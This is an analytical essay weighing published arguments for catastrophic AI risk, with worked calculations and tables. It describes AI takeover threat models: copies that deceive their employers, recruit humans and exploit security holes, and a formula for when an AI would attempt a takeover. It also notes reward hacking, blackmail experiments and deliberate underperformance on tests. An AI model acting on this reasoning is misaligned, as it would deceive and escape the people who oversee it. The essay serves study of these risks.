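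Training can exploit a mistake without any hostile intent. A mechanical procedure much like the one that trains models produced the change that made the classifier label the cat as guacamole. Training reinforces whatever scores well, so developers who accidentally reward an AI for hiding its errors may get one that hides them. Arbital's *AI safety mindset* argues that keeping a smarter-than-human AI from becoming an adversary is hard for designers in much the same way as facing an intelligent adversary. But the procedure for attacking a classifier maximises its error, while training maximises a score that developers chose because it usually goes with good behaviour. The comparison with an attacker is therefore only as strong as the evidence that high scores go with harm.

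Pope also argues that an AI can be aligned without resisting every possible manipulation. He says extreme pain or starvation could make any person act badly, and that people with good values try to avoid such situations. Carlini is much more pessimistic about robustness, but his advice to alignment researchers is compatible with Pope's view. He tells them to make sure the adversarial example problem is not a special case of the one they choose, "because if it is, you're going to lose".

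### From every program to a particular program

Some writers have tried to show that a superintelligence would be uncontrollable by considering every possible program. Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016), in *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, a paper that appeared in a journal in 2021, rely on Turing's theorem that no procedure can tell, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. Their proof is a reduction, like the one for Rabin's encryption scheme:

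1. Suppose somebody has a procedure, Harm, that correctly tells whether any given program will harm people when it runs on a given input.
2. Take any program T and any input I. Write a new program that first runs T on I, in isolation, and then does something harmful.
3. The new program causes harm if T stops. If T never stops, the new program never reaches the harmful part.
4. Harm could therefore tell whether any program stops, which Turing proved impossible, so Harm can't exist.

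This proof is valid. Alfonseca and colleagues then assume that a superintelligence could simulate any program, and conclude that nobody could compute whether it was safe to let one act. That doesn't follow, for the same reason that Turing's theorem doesn't make any particular cipher secure. Even if no single procedure can check every program, each program can still have a procedure that checks it correctly. For example, anyone can prove that a program that prints "hello" and stops is harmless.

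The assumption that a superintelligence can simulate any program doesn't distinguish it from an ordinary laptop, which can do the same within the limits of its memory. If the argument worked for a superintelligence, it would also work for a laptop. Alfonseca and colleagues acknowledge that people run programs on their phones every day without any formal guarantee, and are confident "for all practical purposes" that these won't start a nuclear war. They doubt that the same confidence would be justified for a superintelligence. They may well be right, but the grounds for that doubt would be the AI's capabilities and goals, since the theorem applies equally to the phone.

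Particular hard cases can also turn out to be solvable. Among programs of a given size that eventually stop, a busy beaver is one that writes the most symbols. No general method can identify busy beavers, and Alfonseca and colleagues used them to illustrate how hard containment would be. They mentioned about forty programs with five internal states that people believed, but had not proved, would run for ever. In 2024 an online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge settled every five-state case with a computer-checked proof.

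Developers don't need to judge correctly whether every program is safe. They could run only the programs they can prove safe and refuse the rest, including many harmless ones. They also choose what to build, so they can try to build something easy to check. Roman Yampolskiy believes that powerful AI can't be contained, but he too notes in *On Controllability of AI* (2020) that Alfonseca and colleagues prove their result "only for arbitrary programs".

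Engineers already use formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a program does what it should, for jobs such as scheduling trains. Alfonseca and colleagues reply that these methods work only for very restricted programs, and that a machine able to help with epidemics, poverty or climate change couldn't be so restricted. This is a claim about engineering, and better verification tools could prove it wrong. A misaligned AI might make verification harder by deliberately writing programs that are difficult to check. Cautious developers could refuse to run those programs too, but they would lose whatever useful work the programs would have done.

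## Arguments and safety rules that assume only limited capabilities

Several arguments for catastrophic AI risk don't assume an AI that can outthink humanity. They use a bounded-capability threat model, which assumes that an AI or its user has only specified, limited abilities. Developers can often find out whether existing systems have those abilities.

### Outnumbered by AIs no cleverer than people

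In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), an essay on his blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued that AIs could overpower humanity because there could be so many of them. He asked readers to suppose that AI systems able to do whatever a person could do working remotely from a computer were coordinating to overthrow humanity. Training a system takes far more computation than running it, so the computers that trained the first one could then run a huge number of copies.

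Karnofsky took his figures from a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra. He assumed that training would take 10^30 arithmetic operations and that each copy would need 10^14 operations per second. The calculation goes like this:

1. Dividing 10^30 by 10^14 gives 10^16 seconds of running time.
2. A year has about 3.15 × 10^7 seconds, so this is about 317 million years, which Karnofsky rounds to 300 million.
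3. If the computers took a year to train the system, they can run about 300 million copies side by side for the following year.
4. The world has about 5 billion people of working age, so there would be about 6% as many copies as workers.

A copy that runs day and night also works more than four times as many hours as a full-time employee, so 300 million copies would work as many hours as about 1.3 billion such employees. Karnofsky expected the number of copies to grow as the AIs earned money, rented more computers and found ways to run more copies on each one.

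The population estimate depends on the ratio between two uncertain numbers, the compute needed to train the AI and the compute needed to run it. Karnofsky's figure for running it was a tenth of the report's central estimate, and changing only that figure to the central estimate would cut the population to about 30 million. But his training figure was also on the low side, and he says that using the central estimates for both would give a larger population than his.

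Some of Karnofsky's inputs now look less favourable to his argument. Developers now get better answers by letting a model compute for longer on each question. If human-level work needed a hundred times the computation he assumed, the same machines would support 3 million copies. He also assumed that human-level AI would arrive around 2036. If it came sooner, from a training run of only 10^28 operations, the starting population would fall by another factor of a hundred. People would have less time to prepare, but they would face fewer copies at the start.

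Other changes strengthen the argument. In 2022 Karnofsky could only conjecture that AIs would speed up AI research. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, has since examined this using Anthropic's private data, in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). AP (2026) reported METR's finding that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as quickly as a year earlier. Outsiders can't fully check this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative. The AIs in Karnofsky's scenario also escape by finding security holes, which he guessed were widespread. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), its model Astra, given the right tools and access, can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

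One objection is that people could still switch off the computers that the copies run on. Karnofsky answers that AIs could use persuasion, money or threats to get people to rent servers for them, or could pretend to do a company's work while using its machines for their own plans. He also says that AIs belonging to rival companies wouldn't keep one another in check if they sided with each other against humanity.

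That last reply is about the AIs' goals, and the argument depends heavily on it. Copies of a single model might well share a goal because they have the same weights. Their failures would also be correlated, so a 1% chance that the model is misaligned is a 1% chance that all 300 million copies are. AIs from rival companies lack this reason to take the same side, and humanity's position is much better if they take different sides.

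The population's growth also depends on hardware. If the training run used a tenth of the world's suitable computers, taking over the rest would multiply the number of copies by at most ten, until somebody built more chips or found more efficient methods.

Karnofsky still makes strong assumptions. Three hundred million tireless workers following one plan would be more capable than any organisation in history, even if none of them was a genius. But the size of this workforce depends on measurable quantities, so anyone who knows what a system costs to train and run can recalculate it. No one can check a claim about strategies beyond human imagination in this way.

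### Losing control without a takeover

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes how people could lose control of their future without an attack or a sudden jump in AI's abilities. Economies and governments currently serve people fairly well. Kulveit and colleagues think this is partly because people steer them on purpose, by voting or choosing what to buy, and partly because these institutions can't function without human work. In the United States, pay for labour has stayed at around 60% of economic output for over a century, and consumer spending is about 70%, so most of the economy is people making things for other people.

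If AI did the work people are now paid to do, most people would lose their wages and their power as customers. A government that taxed AI companies rather than workers would have less reason to care what workers wanted. A firm whose managers insisted on checking every decision would lose business to one that let AI decide faster. People could try to stop this through politics, but the companies that profit from replacing them could spend some of that profit on politics too.

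This could happen even if every AI did exactly what its owner asked. Showing that AIs will reliably follow instructions would therefore answer Yudkowsky and Soares but not Kulveit and colleagues, who say that aligning AI systems with their designers' intentions is not enough.

People might even get richer as they lost influence. Suppose an economy produces 100 units a year and pays 60 of them in wages. If output grows tenfold while labour's share falls from 60% to 10%, wages rise to 100 units. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. Absolute disempowerment is worse, because AI systems outbid people for land and energy until some people can't afford to live.

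The argument makes the ambitious assumption that AI will be able to replace people cheaply across a very broad range of work, though it need not surpass every human expert. Earlier machines took over particular tasks, such as weaving, and people moved on to other work. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to compete for that other work as well. If some essential part of production still required people, employers would have to compete for them, and wages might rise as everything else got cheaper.

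*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that accounts of gradual disempowerment assume uninterrupted progress in AI. The objection weakens any forecast with a date more than it weakens the argument itself, because a ten-year pause would only delay disempowerment unless people used the time to change who owns the machines or how governments raise money.

The disagreement is about whether they would. A sceptic can point out that people will go on voting after they stop working, and could vote themselves a share of the profits. Kulveit and colleagues accept that redistribution might keep people comfortable, but doubt that it would preserve their influence. Oil-rich states are a partial test, because their governments can fund themselves from oil revenue instead of taxing their citizens' work. Many of them are autocracies, but Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained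 one, which is some evidence that institutions can outlast a government's need for people's taxes. However, a state run by AI might not need human soldiers and officials, as oil states still do.

Parts of this argument can be tested in practice. If AI spread through most industries and labour's share of output stayed near 60%, that would be evidence against the argument, while a steep fall would be evidence for it. The claim that the loss of influence would be permanent is much harder to check while the loss can still be prevented.

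### Measuring what AI adds to a person's ability

Misuse arguments assume that AI lets people with limited skill do more than they otherwise could, for example in biology or hacking. The AI doesn't need harmful goals, because the user supplies them. Researchers call the increase in what people can do "uplift". *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) defines it as a change in people's capability or performance caused by having AI. To measure uplift, researchers randomly assign people to work with or without AI and compare the results. If people chose for themselves, the most motivated and skilled might all choose AI, and researchers couldn't separate its effect from the effects of motivation and skill.

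*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind in a physical laboratory. In the summer of 2025, 153 people, mostly undergraduates with little laboratory experience, had eight weeks to attempt five tasks that model the work of producing a virus. Everyone could search the internet, and 77 could also use the leading AI models with the safety filters off. The participants worked alone and received no instruction beyond safety training and a lesson in using AI. The judges didn't know which group anyone was in.

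| Measure | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Finished all three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
| Succeeded at the task where AI seemed to help most | 68.8% | 55.3% |

Neither difference was statistically significant. Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks and estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success at a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI also tended to get further before failing. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Over the eight weeks, the people with AI became somewhat less confident in it, while the people without it became more confident that it would have helped.

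So few people finished the core tasks that the result can't rule out that AI made a difference. Even if AI had doubled the success rate, a trial of this size would probably have missed the effect. The pooled estimate is more informative, and makes a threefold improvement from those models look unlikely.

The study is weaker evidence about later models. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reviewed the participants' conversations and found that the AI had often given wrong advice, including on a step done entirely on a computer. The AI's mistakes therefore contributed to some failures that had looked like a lack of practical skill, and models from 2026 no longer make several of those mistakes.

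AI helps novices more when the whole task is on a screen. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) tested 57 novices on computer-based work, and the review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) reports that those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) compares earlier trials and lists no significant effect for Anthropic's Claude 3 in 2024 and a 2.53-fold improvement for the later Claude Opus 4. The trials used different tasks, so these numbers don't show a clear trend, but each trial could have had a different result.

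Uplift is only one factor in the risk. If N people attempt an attack each year, each has a small chance p of succeeding without AI, and AI multiplies that chance by u, then the expected number of successful attacks is

N × p × u

Without AI, a thousand attempts a year, each with a one in 100,000 chance of success, would lead to one successful attack a century on average. An uplift of 1.4 would raise this to 1.4 a century, and an uplift of 4 would raise it to four. A trial measures the uplift, u, but the number of attempts, N, and the chance of success, p, have to be estimated from the history of terrorism and guesses about who would try. AI could also increase N by making an attack look feasible to people who would otherwise not attempt one.

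### Capability thresholds

AI companies have built safety rules around arguments like these. A capability threshold is a level of tested ability at which a developer or a law requires stronger safeguards. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect in July 2026, sets four:

| Area | What the AI could do |
|---|---|
| Known chemical and biological weapons | Significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use them |
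| New chemical and biological weapons | Replace the rare specialists whom a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit |
| Misaligned AI in high-stakes settings | Plausibly carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely |
| Automated research | Replace all of the company's researchers at a competitive cost, or double the pace of AI progress |

None of these requires a superintelligence. The third describes an AI with extensive access and only "moderate capacity" for independent action and subterfuge. Such a system, working inside an AI company, might tamper with its successors' training or with the evidence people use to judge whether those successors are safe. People could lose control of AI this way starting with a system much weaker than Sable is at the end of Yudkowsky and Soares's story.

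Anthropic defines doubling the pace as fitting two normal years of gains into one. If a normal year brings three times as much computing power and methods three times as efficient, the combined gain is ninefold, so doubling the pace means an 81-fold gain in a year. This definition is specific enough that someone with access to a company's data could show that the company hasn't met it.

OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes two levels of capability. High capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and Critical capability could open new ones. The *Preparedness Framework* requires OpenAI to have adequate safeguards before it releases a High model. A Critical model also needs them during development. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that the company was revising this framework. Google DeepMind's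 Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025) calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels, at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm without added safeguards.

A capability threshold matters only if crossing it has consequences. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic's original policy committed the company to pausing development if it couldn't put the required safeguards in place in time. Since February 2026, Anthropic has separated the measures it will take regardless of what other developers do from the stricter ones it thinks the whole industry should take, and it no longer promises to follow the stricter ones alone. Anthropic argues that if careful developers paused, careless ones would take the lead.

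### How large a catastrophe is

The word "catastrophic" in these rules covers harms of very different sizes.

| Source | What counts |
|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | More than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion of property damage, from a single incident |
| A definition offered by METR | Thousands of deaths, or the equivalent of billions of dollars of damage |
| OpenAI, for "severe harm" | Thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage |
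| Anthropic | Harms such as existential threats or the fundamental destabilisation of global systems, with no figure |

SB 53, a law on the most advanced AI models, has been in force since January 2026. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to harm on this scale. The risk counts only if the model would contribute by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

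Lawmakers had good reason to choose a low figure, because people can investigate an incident that kills 50 and learn from it. But a death toll of 50 is about 160 million times smaller than the world's population, so strong evidence for a catastrophic risk in California's sense is weak evidence that AI will cause extinction. A writer who moves from one sense to the other changes the meaning of "catastrophe", much as others change the meaning of "superintelligence". The definition also leaves out gradual disempowerment, because people who lost their influence over fifty years might never be able to point to a single incident.

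### Arguing that a model is unable to do harm

Engineers in aviation and nuclear power write safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The simplest safety case for an AI is that it lacks the ability to cause a given harm. A developer lists the ways the harm could happen, finds an ability that all of them require, and tests for it under conditions that favour the model, such as good tools and a task easier than the real one. If the model still fails, it would presumably fail at the real task too.

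Such a case requires no claims about the model's motives, which makes it attractive while models are weak. Anthropic expects early safety arguments about sabotage to "rely heavily on capability limitations", and to need other support as models improve. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, already reflects this change. Only the first of the report's eight claims about misaligned AI is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities. Most of the others concern how likely various kinds of misalignment are and whether the company's safeguards would limit the damage. As models become more capable, developers have to rely more on claims about motives, which critics say are the hardest to test.

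The argument from inability also depends on how accurately the test measures ability. A model might fail because the testers used it badly or because it underperformed on purpose. Even a perfect test supports the conclusion only if every route to the harm requires the tested ability.

### When nobody can rule a capability out

In May 2025 Anthropic activated stronger safeguards, called ASL-3, as a precaution when it released Claude Opus 4. It had not established that the model had crossed the threshold that required them. Anthropic had ruled this out for earlier models but said it could no longer do so. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* at the time let a model keep the weaker safeguards only if its abilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. The stronger safeguards therefore applied unless the developer could show that the model was safe enough for the weaker ones.

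OpenAI took a similar approach in August 2026, when it announced that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra, a model still in development. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company was pausing internal work that didn't meet stricter security requirements. On 1 September, 25 days after that report, OpenAI concluded from further tests that Astra did meet the Critical threshold. If the company had waited for confirmation before pausing that work, it would have spent those weeks developing a Critical model under weaker protection.

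A simple calculation shows when this policy makes sense. Let p be the chance that the model has the dangerous ability, L the loss to expect if it does and nobody adds safeguards, and s the cost of safeguards that would prevent the loss. The safeguards are worth having when

p × L > s

If the loss from a disaster would be a hundred times the cost of the safeguards, a 1% chance of disaster is enough to justify them. Someone who insists on proof before acting is in effect asking for a probability close to 100%, which is reasonable only if the safeguards cost nearly as much as the disaster. They usually cost much less, though Constantin puts the computing overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%.

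The same formula causes problems when L has no limit. If someone treats human extinction as an infinite loss, any chance of it above zero justifies any precaution, including a ban on all computers. Thresholds avoid this partly because they concern particular abilities, so a developer can meet the burden of proof by testing for them. No developer could prove that a future system will lack abilities that nobody has described. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection to restricting people on the basis of speculation is therefore much stronger against a ban that no developer could earn an exemption from than against safeguards that stop applying if tests show a system lacks the specified abilities.

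Precaution can also apply to models that don't exist yet. Anthropic counts its research threshold as met if it observes or expects a doubling of the pace of progress. In a filing of 10 November 2026, quoted in Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), the company said it had met the threshold based on what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". Five days earlier, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) had agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in July was low, but judged it plausible that those models had already crossed an early warning threshold. A rule that relies on expectations gives people more time to act, but it is harder for outsiders to check because they have to assess the company's forecast as well as its test results.

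### What a limited threat model leaves out

A threat model covers only the dangers its writers thought of. Yudkowsky and Soares's cavalry officer of 1825, for example, would not have listed guided missiles. Someone who expects AI to surpass people can reasonably say that people are least likely to list its most dangerous abilities.

Companies disagree even about dangers they have already imagined. OpenAI handles persuasion outside its Preparedness Framework, through rules for its models' behaviour and limits on political uses of its products, while Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework has a threshold for harmful manipulation. In Karnofsky's scenario, the AIs recruit human allies. If he is right, OpenAI's framework leaves out persuasion even though a takeover might well depend on it.

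Defenders of limited threat models reply that people can find and fill the gaps. Anthropic's policy has gone through nine versions since September 2023. The company's August report lists "Threat modeling is sufficient" as a separate claim, so a critic can refute it by describing a plausible route to catastrophe that the report doesn't cover.

Revision can weaken rules as well as improve them, as happened with Anthropic's promise to pause. Anthropic also admits that it can't yet say in much detail which tests will decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. A company that doesn't settle on the tests in advance can move the threshold after seeing the results. Its claim that a model is below the threshold then becomes as hard to refute as the claims of the defenders whom Barnett and colleagues criticise.

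The reply also assumes that people will survive the first sign of an omission. OpenAI's revision followed a breach of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, and the company was able to learn from it. If a missing danger first appeared as an AI taking control of the world, nobody could write the next version. Models that assume limited capabilities are therefore a good way to argue for specific safeguards now, but a list with no route to extinction is only weak evidence that none exists.

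## Which assumptions the published arguments depend on

One way to test whether an argument depends on superintelligence is to assume weaker AI instead. Suppose AI systems could do any job that people do at a computer about as well as a leading human specialist, and that their owners could run huge numbers of copies. Such systems might make discoveries, as large teams of human experts do, but nobody could explain their success by appealing to strategies that no such team would ever think of. The argument depends on superintelligence if its conclusion fails or becomes much less likely under this weaker assumption.

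The table gives the results for six published arguments. Four are by Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Soares, Karnofsky, and Kulveit and colleagues. The other two are more technical. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) divides the case for catastrophe into six premises and estimates the probability of each. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) proves theorems about when a perfect planner would keep its options open.

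| Argument | Capability it assumes | Result with expert human ability at scale |
|---|---|---|
| Bostrom (2014) | An intellect far beyond humans in virtually all domains of interest | A single system taking over the world becomes much less likely. An AI might still behave well until it is strong enough to attack. |
| Yudkowsky and Soares (2025) | An AI better than every human at almost every mental task, with strategies people can't foresee | Extinction becomes one possible outcome instead of the expected one. |
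| Carlsmith (2021, 2025) | An AI better than the best humans at some tasks that bring power | The argument still works, with a lower chance that the AI would win. |
| Turner and colleagues | A perfect planner | The theorems no longer apply as stated, though later ones cover weaker planners. None of them reaches human disempowerment. |
| Karnofsky (2022) | Hundreds of millions of AIs as able as human remote workers | The conclusion follows if the AIs share a goal. |
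| Kulveit and colleagues (2025) | AI that replaces people cheaply in most work | The conclusion follows even if no AI is misaligned. |

Of the published arguments, Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* depends most on the assumption that AI will find moves people would miss. Without that assumption, humanity might still lose to millions of expert-level AIs, but the outcome would depend on who controlled the computers and whether the AIs sided with one another, so the book's title would no longer be a safe prediction.

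A sceptic could object that large companies already have expert human ability at scale. AI Impacts rewrites the argument for catastrophe with "corporation" in place of "AI". Corporations pursue goals that differ from the public's and can do far more than any individual, yet few people expect them to end humanity. The obvious reply is that companies consist of people, who can refuse orders, resign or call the police, while a workforce of AI copies might do none of these things. But this reply relies on a claim about how the AIs would behave, so the arguments that pass the test still depend on a claim about motives or, in Kulveit and colleagues' case, about institutions.

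### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith, who worked at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, asked how likely AI was to take power from humanity and thereby cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. He used "existential catastrophe" to mean, roughly, an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures open to humanity.

He set a fairly low bar for capability. An AI has "advanced capability" if it outperforms the best humans at some set of tasks that bring significant power in today's world, such as scientific research, hacking, persuasion or military strategy. The systems that worried him must also make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives, and must understand what they would gain from having power over people. He called systems with all three properties APS, for advanced, planning and strategically aware.

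Each of his estimates assumes that the premises above it are true:

| | Premise | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems by 2070 | 65% |
| 2 | People have strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| 3 | Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would but still look attractive to use | 40% |
| 4 | Some systems in use seek power in unintended ways and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
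| 5 | This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
| 6 | That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

The product is 5.1%, which Carlsmith gives as about 5%. Someone who accepts a premise outright can replace its estimate with 100% and multiply again:

| Premises granted | Product |
|---|---|
| None | 5% |
| 1 | 8% |
| 5 | 13% |
| 1 and 5 | 20% |
| 2, 3, 4 and 6 | 26% |

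AI's results in mathematics and hacking during 2026 make 65% look low for the first premise, but raising it to 100% would add only three percentage points to the total. The fifth premise matters more. Anyone who assumes that an AI can get around every obstacle has in effect granted this premise too, because such an AI could turn any serious bid for power into a takeover. With both premises at 100%, the total is 20%, which still leaves an 80% chance that this kind of catastrophe doesn't happen.

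Most of the remaining doubt comes from the third and fourth premises. Carlsmith thought it would be very hard to build an AI that would never seek power in any situation, but he was much less sure how hard it would be to build one that behaves well in the situations it will actually meet, which is all developers need. He expected tests to reveal many problems, and companies to worry about lawsuits and public anger. On the fourth premise, he thought smaller accidents might lead people to act before the damage reached a trillion dollars, about the cost of six Hurricane Katrinas.

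*A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (Hadshar, 2023) found strong evidence that AIs sometimes follow the letter of their instructions but miss the point. For example, OpenAI trained an agent to play a boat-racing game and rewarded it for hitting targets along the course. The agent went round in circles, crashing and catching fire, instead of heading for the finish, because this scored more points. The review found no public example of a misaligned AI seeking power. The blackmail experiments of 2025 have since come closer, though in invented scenarios. Neither kind of evidence shows how often a dangerous system would look good enough for a company to sell, which is a large part of the third premise.

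Carlsmith's estimates were tentative. When he used low and high estimates for the premises, the overall probability ranged from about 1% to about 40%. He also worried that a long list of premises could bias the answer downwards, because people hesitate to call any single step nearly certain. As a check, he compressed the argument into three premises with estimates of 65%, 35% and 20%, which again gives about 5%. This check is weak because he chose the new numbers to be consistent with the old ones. He would also have added a percentage point or two for catastrophes that can happen without all six premises being true.

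By May 2022 his estimate had risen above 10%. He didn't publish new figures for the separate premises in the report. With the old figures for the others, certainty about the first premise would have raised the product only to 8%, so faster progress in AI can't explain the whole change unless he had also become more pessimistic about a later premise. A chapter he published in 2025 uses the same six premises, worded slightly more briefly.

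### How capability affects motives

The third and fourth premises are about motives, but they depend on assumptions about capability as the first and fifth do, because whether an AI tries to take power depends partly on whether it could succeed. AI Impacts gives the example of a person looking for romance. Control of the universe might well help, but it is so hard to get that hardly anyone looking for romance would consider it.

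Suppose an AI cares only about results. Let b be the value to it of carrying on with its job, w the value of a successful takeover, and f the value of a failed one. It does better by attempting a takeover if its chance of success, p, satisfies

p > (b − f) / (w − f)

If an AI values a successful takeover at 100, a failed one at 0 and carrying on with its job at 60 (invented numbers), it should attempt a takeover only if its chance of success is above 60%. If carrying on is worth 95, it should wait until that chance is above 95%. Bostrom's "treacherous turn" could happen this way without any change in the AI's goals. A reader who replaces superintelligence with expert human ability has to lower the probability of the fourth premise as well as the fifth, because fewer AIs would think a takeover worth attempting.

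Greater capability can also widen the gap between what designers reward and what they want. Hadshar describes experiments in which designers gave AI agents a flawed goal, and the more capable agents departed further from what the designers intended. Sometimes the change came suddenly as capability increased. This is another reason not to judge a superintelligence's motives by the behaviour of today's systems.

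### What the theorems about power prove

Instrumental convergence is the name for Omohundro's idea that almost any goal gives an AI a reason to acquire resources and stay switched on. Turner and colleagues formalized it mathematically, using an agent that moves between a finite number of states and receives a reward in each, with the rewards representing its goals.

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) explains the reasoning with a simplified version of Pac-Man. The player ends up with a cherry, with an apple, or dead. There are six ways to assign the values 10, 5 and 0 to these outcomes. Death has the highest value in two of them, and a perfect planner stays alive in the other four. The original theorems extend this count to much larger problems. If staying on leaves more final outcomes open than shutting down does, staying on is better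 under most ways of shuffling the rewards.

Turner and colleagues define the power an agent has in a state s as

Power(s) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V*(s) − R(s)]

V*(s) is the most reward that a perfect planner could collect from state s onwards, and R(s) is the reward for being in s. Later rewards count for less, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much each step counts compared with the one before it. E is the average over the goals the agent might have. If every reward is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, a state that the agent can never leave has a power of 1/2. A state from which it can choose between two such states has a power of 2/3, and with three to choose from the power is 3/4.

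The result doesn't follow from the definition alone. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) gives an example in which one action leads to a power of 3/4 and another to a power of 2/3, yet the second is twice as likely to be the best action. In that case, seeking power would be the wrong choice for most goals.

The theorems assume a perfect planner, which always takes the best available action, however far ahead it has to look. This requires better planning than superintelligence does. Nobody could build a perfect planner for a task as complicated as running a business, and Turner and colleagues acknowledge that even superhuman AIs rarely act optimally in complex environments.

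Turner and Tadepalli removed that assumption. They showed that the agent only has to be "retargetable", meaning roughly that whenever its settings lead it to the smaller set of outcomes, someone could rearrange them to lead it to the larger set. This excludes a program that chooses death whatever its settings, but includes one that picks an outcome at random and so stays alive two times out of three. The result therefore covers agents of very limited ability, but because it also covers a random program that isn't seeking anything, "seeking power" can mean very little here.

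### Thorstad's objections

The philosopher David Thorstad thinks these theorems prove much less than the argument for catastrophe needs. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026), he points out that money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. To cause a catastrophe, an AI would have to want power so badly that it would be willing to permanently disempower humanity to get it.

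He makes three objections to Turner and colleagues. One is that they prove something about avoiding shutdown, but the argument needs a reason to expect that AIs will pursue humanity's disempowerment. An AI whose only aim was to save the whales would also have a reason to stay switched on. Resistance to shutdown only makes an already dangerous AI harder to stop. Beyond that, Turner and colleagues only conjecture that optimal agents would gather resources at others' expense, and they say they don't yet understand formally when such agents would disempower anyone else.

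Another objection uses an imaginary place that Thorstad calls Dreamland, a large network of states that replaces the single state representing shutdown. The agent can move between these states but never leave the network, and in each one it does something harmless, such as counting sheep. In the Pac-Man example, replacing death with ten permanent dream states would give twelve possible endings instead of three. A dream state would then have the highest value in ten twelfths (83%) of the possible rankings, whereas death came top in only a third. By the same reasoning as before, most agents would go to Dreamland and stay there.

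If that conclusion is right, engineers can easily make AIs harmless. It may instead be wrong because a sensible agent would see little difference between counting sheep and being off, in which case the number of states was never a good guide to what agents would do. Both possibilities are a problem for forecasting AI behaviour by counting states. The theorems remain true, but the share of goals that favour survival depends on how finely someone divides the alternatives.

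Thorstad's last objection is that facts about shuffled goals are little evidence of the goals an agent has. He imagines a man who could help an old lady across the street, rob her, blackmail her or murder her, and who values these actions at 1, −100, −150 and −500. If someone shuffled the four values at random, a crime would have the highest value three times out of four. But the man's upbringing didn't assign the values at random, so it doesn't follow that he was lucky to turn out decent. AI developers don't choose rewards at random either, as Turner and colleagues themselves observe.

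Training might still produce many AIs that want power, but experiments with real systems would have to show this, because the theorems don't model training. Thorstad's own evidence on this point is thin. He asked the language model GPT-4o whether it would give every living person tumours to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and it refused for sensible moral reasons. The answer shows that the model understood what people would want, but it is only weak evidence of how a much more capable AI would act.

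### When power-seeking is predictable

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) defends part of the idea that Thorstad attacks. Tarsney measures an agent's power by the range of prospects it can bring about, where a prospect gives each possible outcome a probability. If one option offers every prospect another does and some more, an agent with randomly chosen goals is more likely to take the first option. If that option extends the range in every direction, as extra money or computing power might, the agent is almost certain to take it.

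Most real choices open up some prospects and close off others, so the rule may give no answer. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. One option lets the agent rule out any one outcome and makes the other three equally likely. The other lets it pick a favourite, which then has a 50% chance, while the rest have about 17% each. An agent that is happy with all but one outcome should take the first option, which guarantees a good result, because the second leaves a 17% chance of the bad one. An agent that cares about a single outcome should take the second, which raises its chance of success from 33% to 50%. Tarsney proved that no complete ranking of options by power can predict such choices without more information about the agent's goals.

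The prediction becomes much stronger if the agent could have absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about any outcome for certain. No other position can be better for it, whatever its goals are. Nearly absolute power is almost as attractive, and an agent may accept large risks to get it. Tarsney adds two exceptions, for an agent that already expects to do very well without power and for one that would have to give up too much to get it. He contrasts this with a world like today's, where even the most powerful people can't hope for anything close to absolute power and trying to get it usually carries great risks. In that world, knowing that power is useful may do relatively little to help predict what AIs will do.

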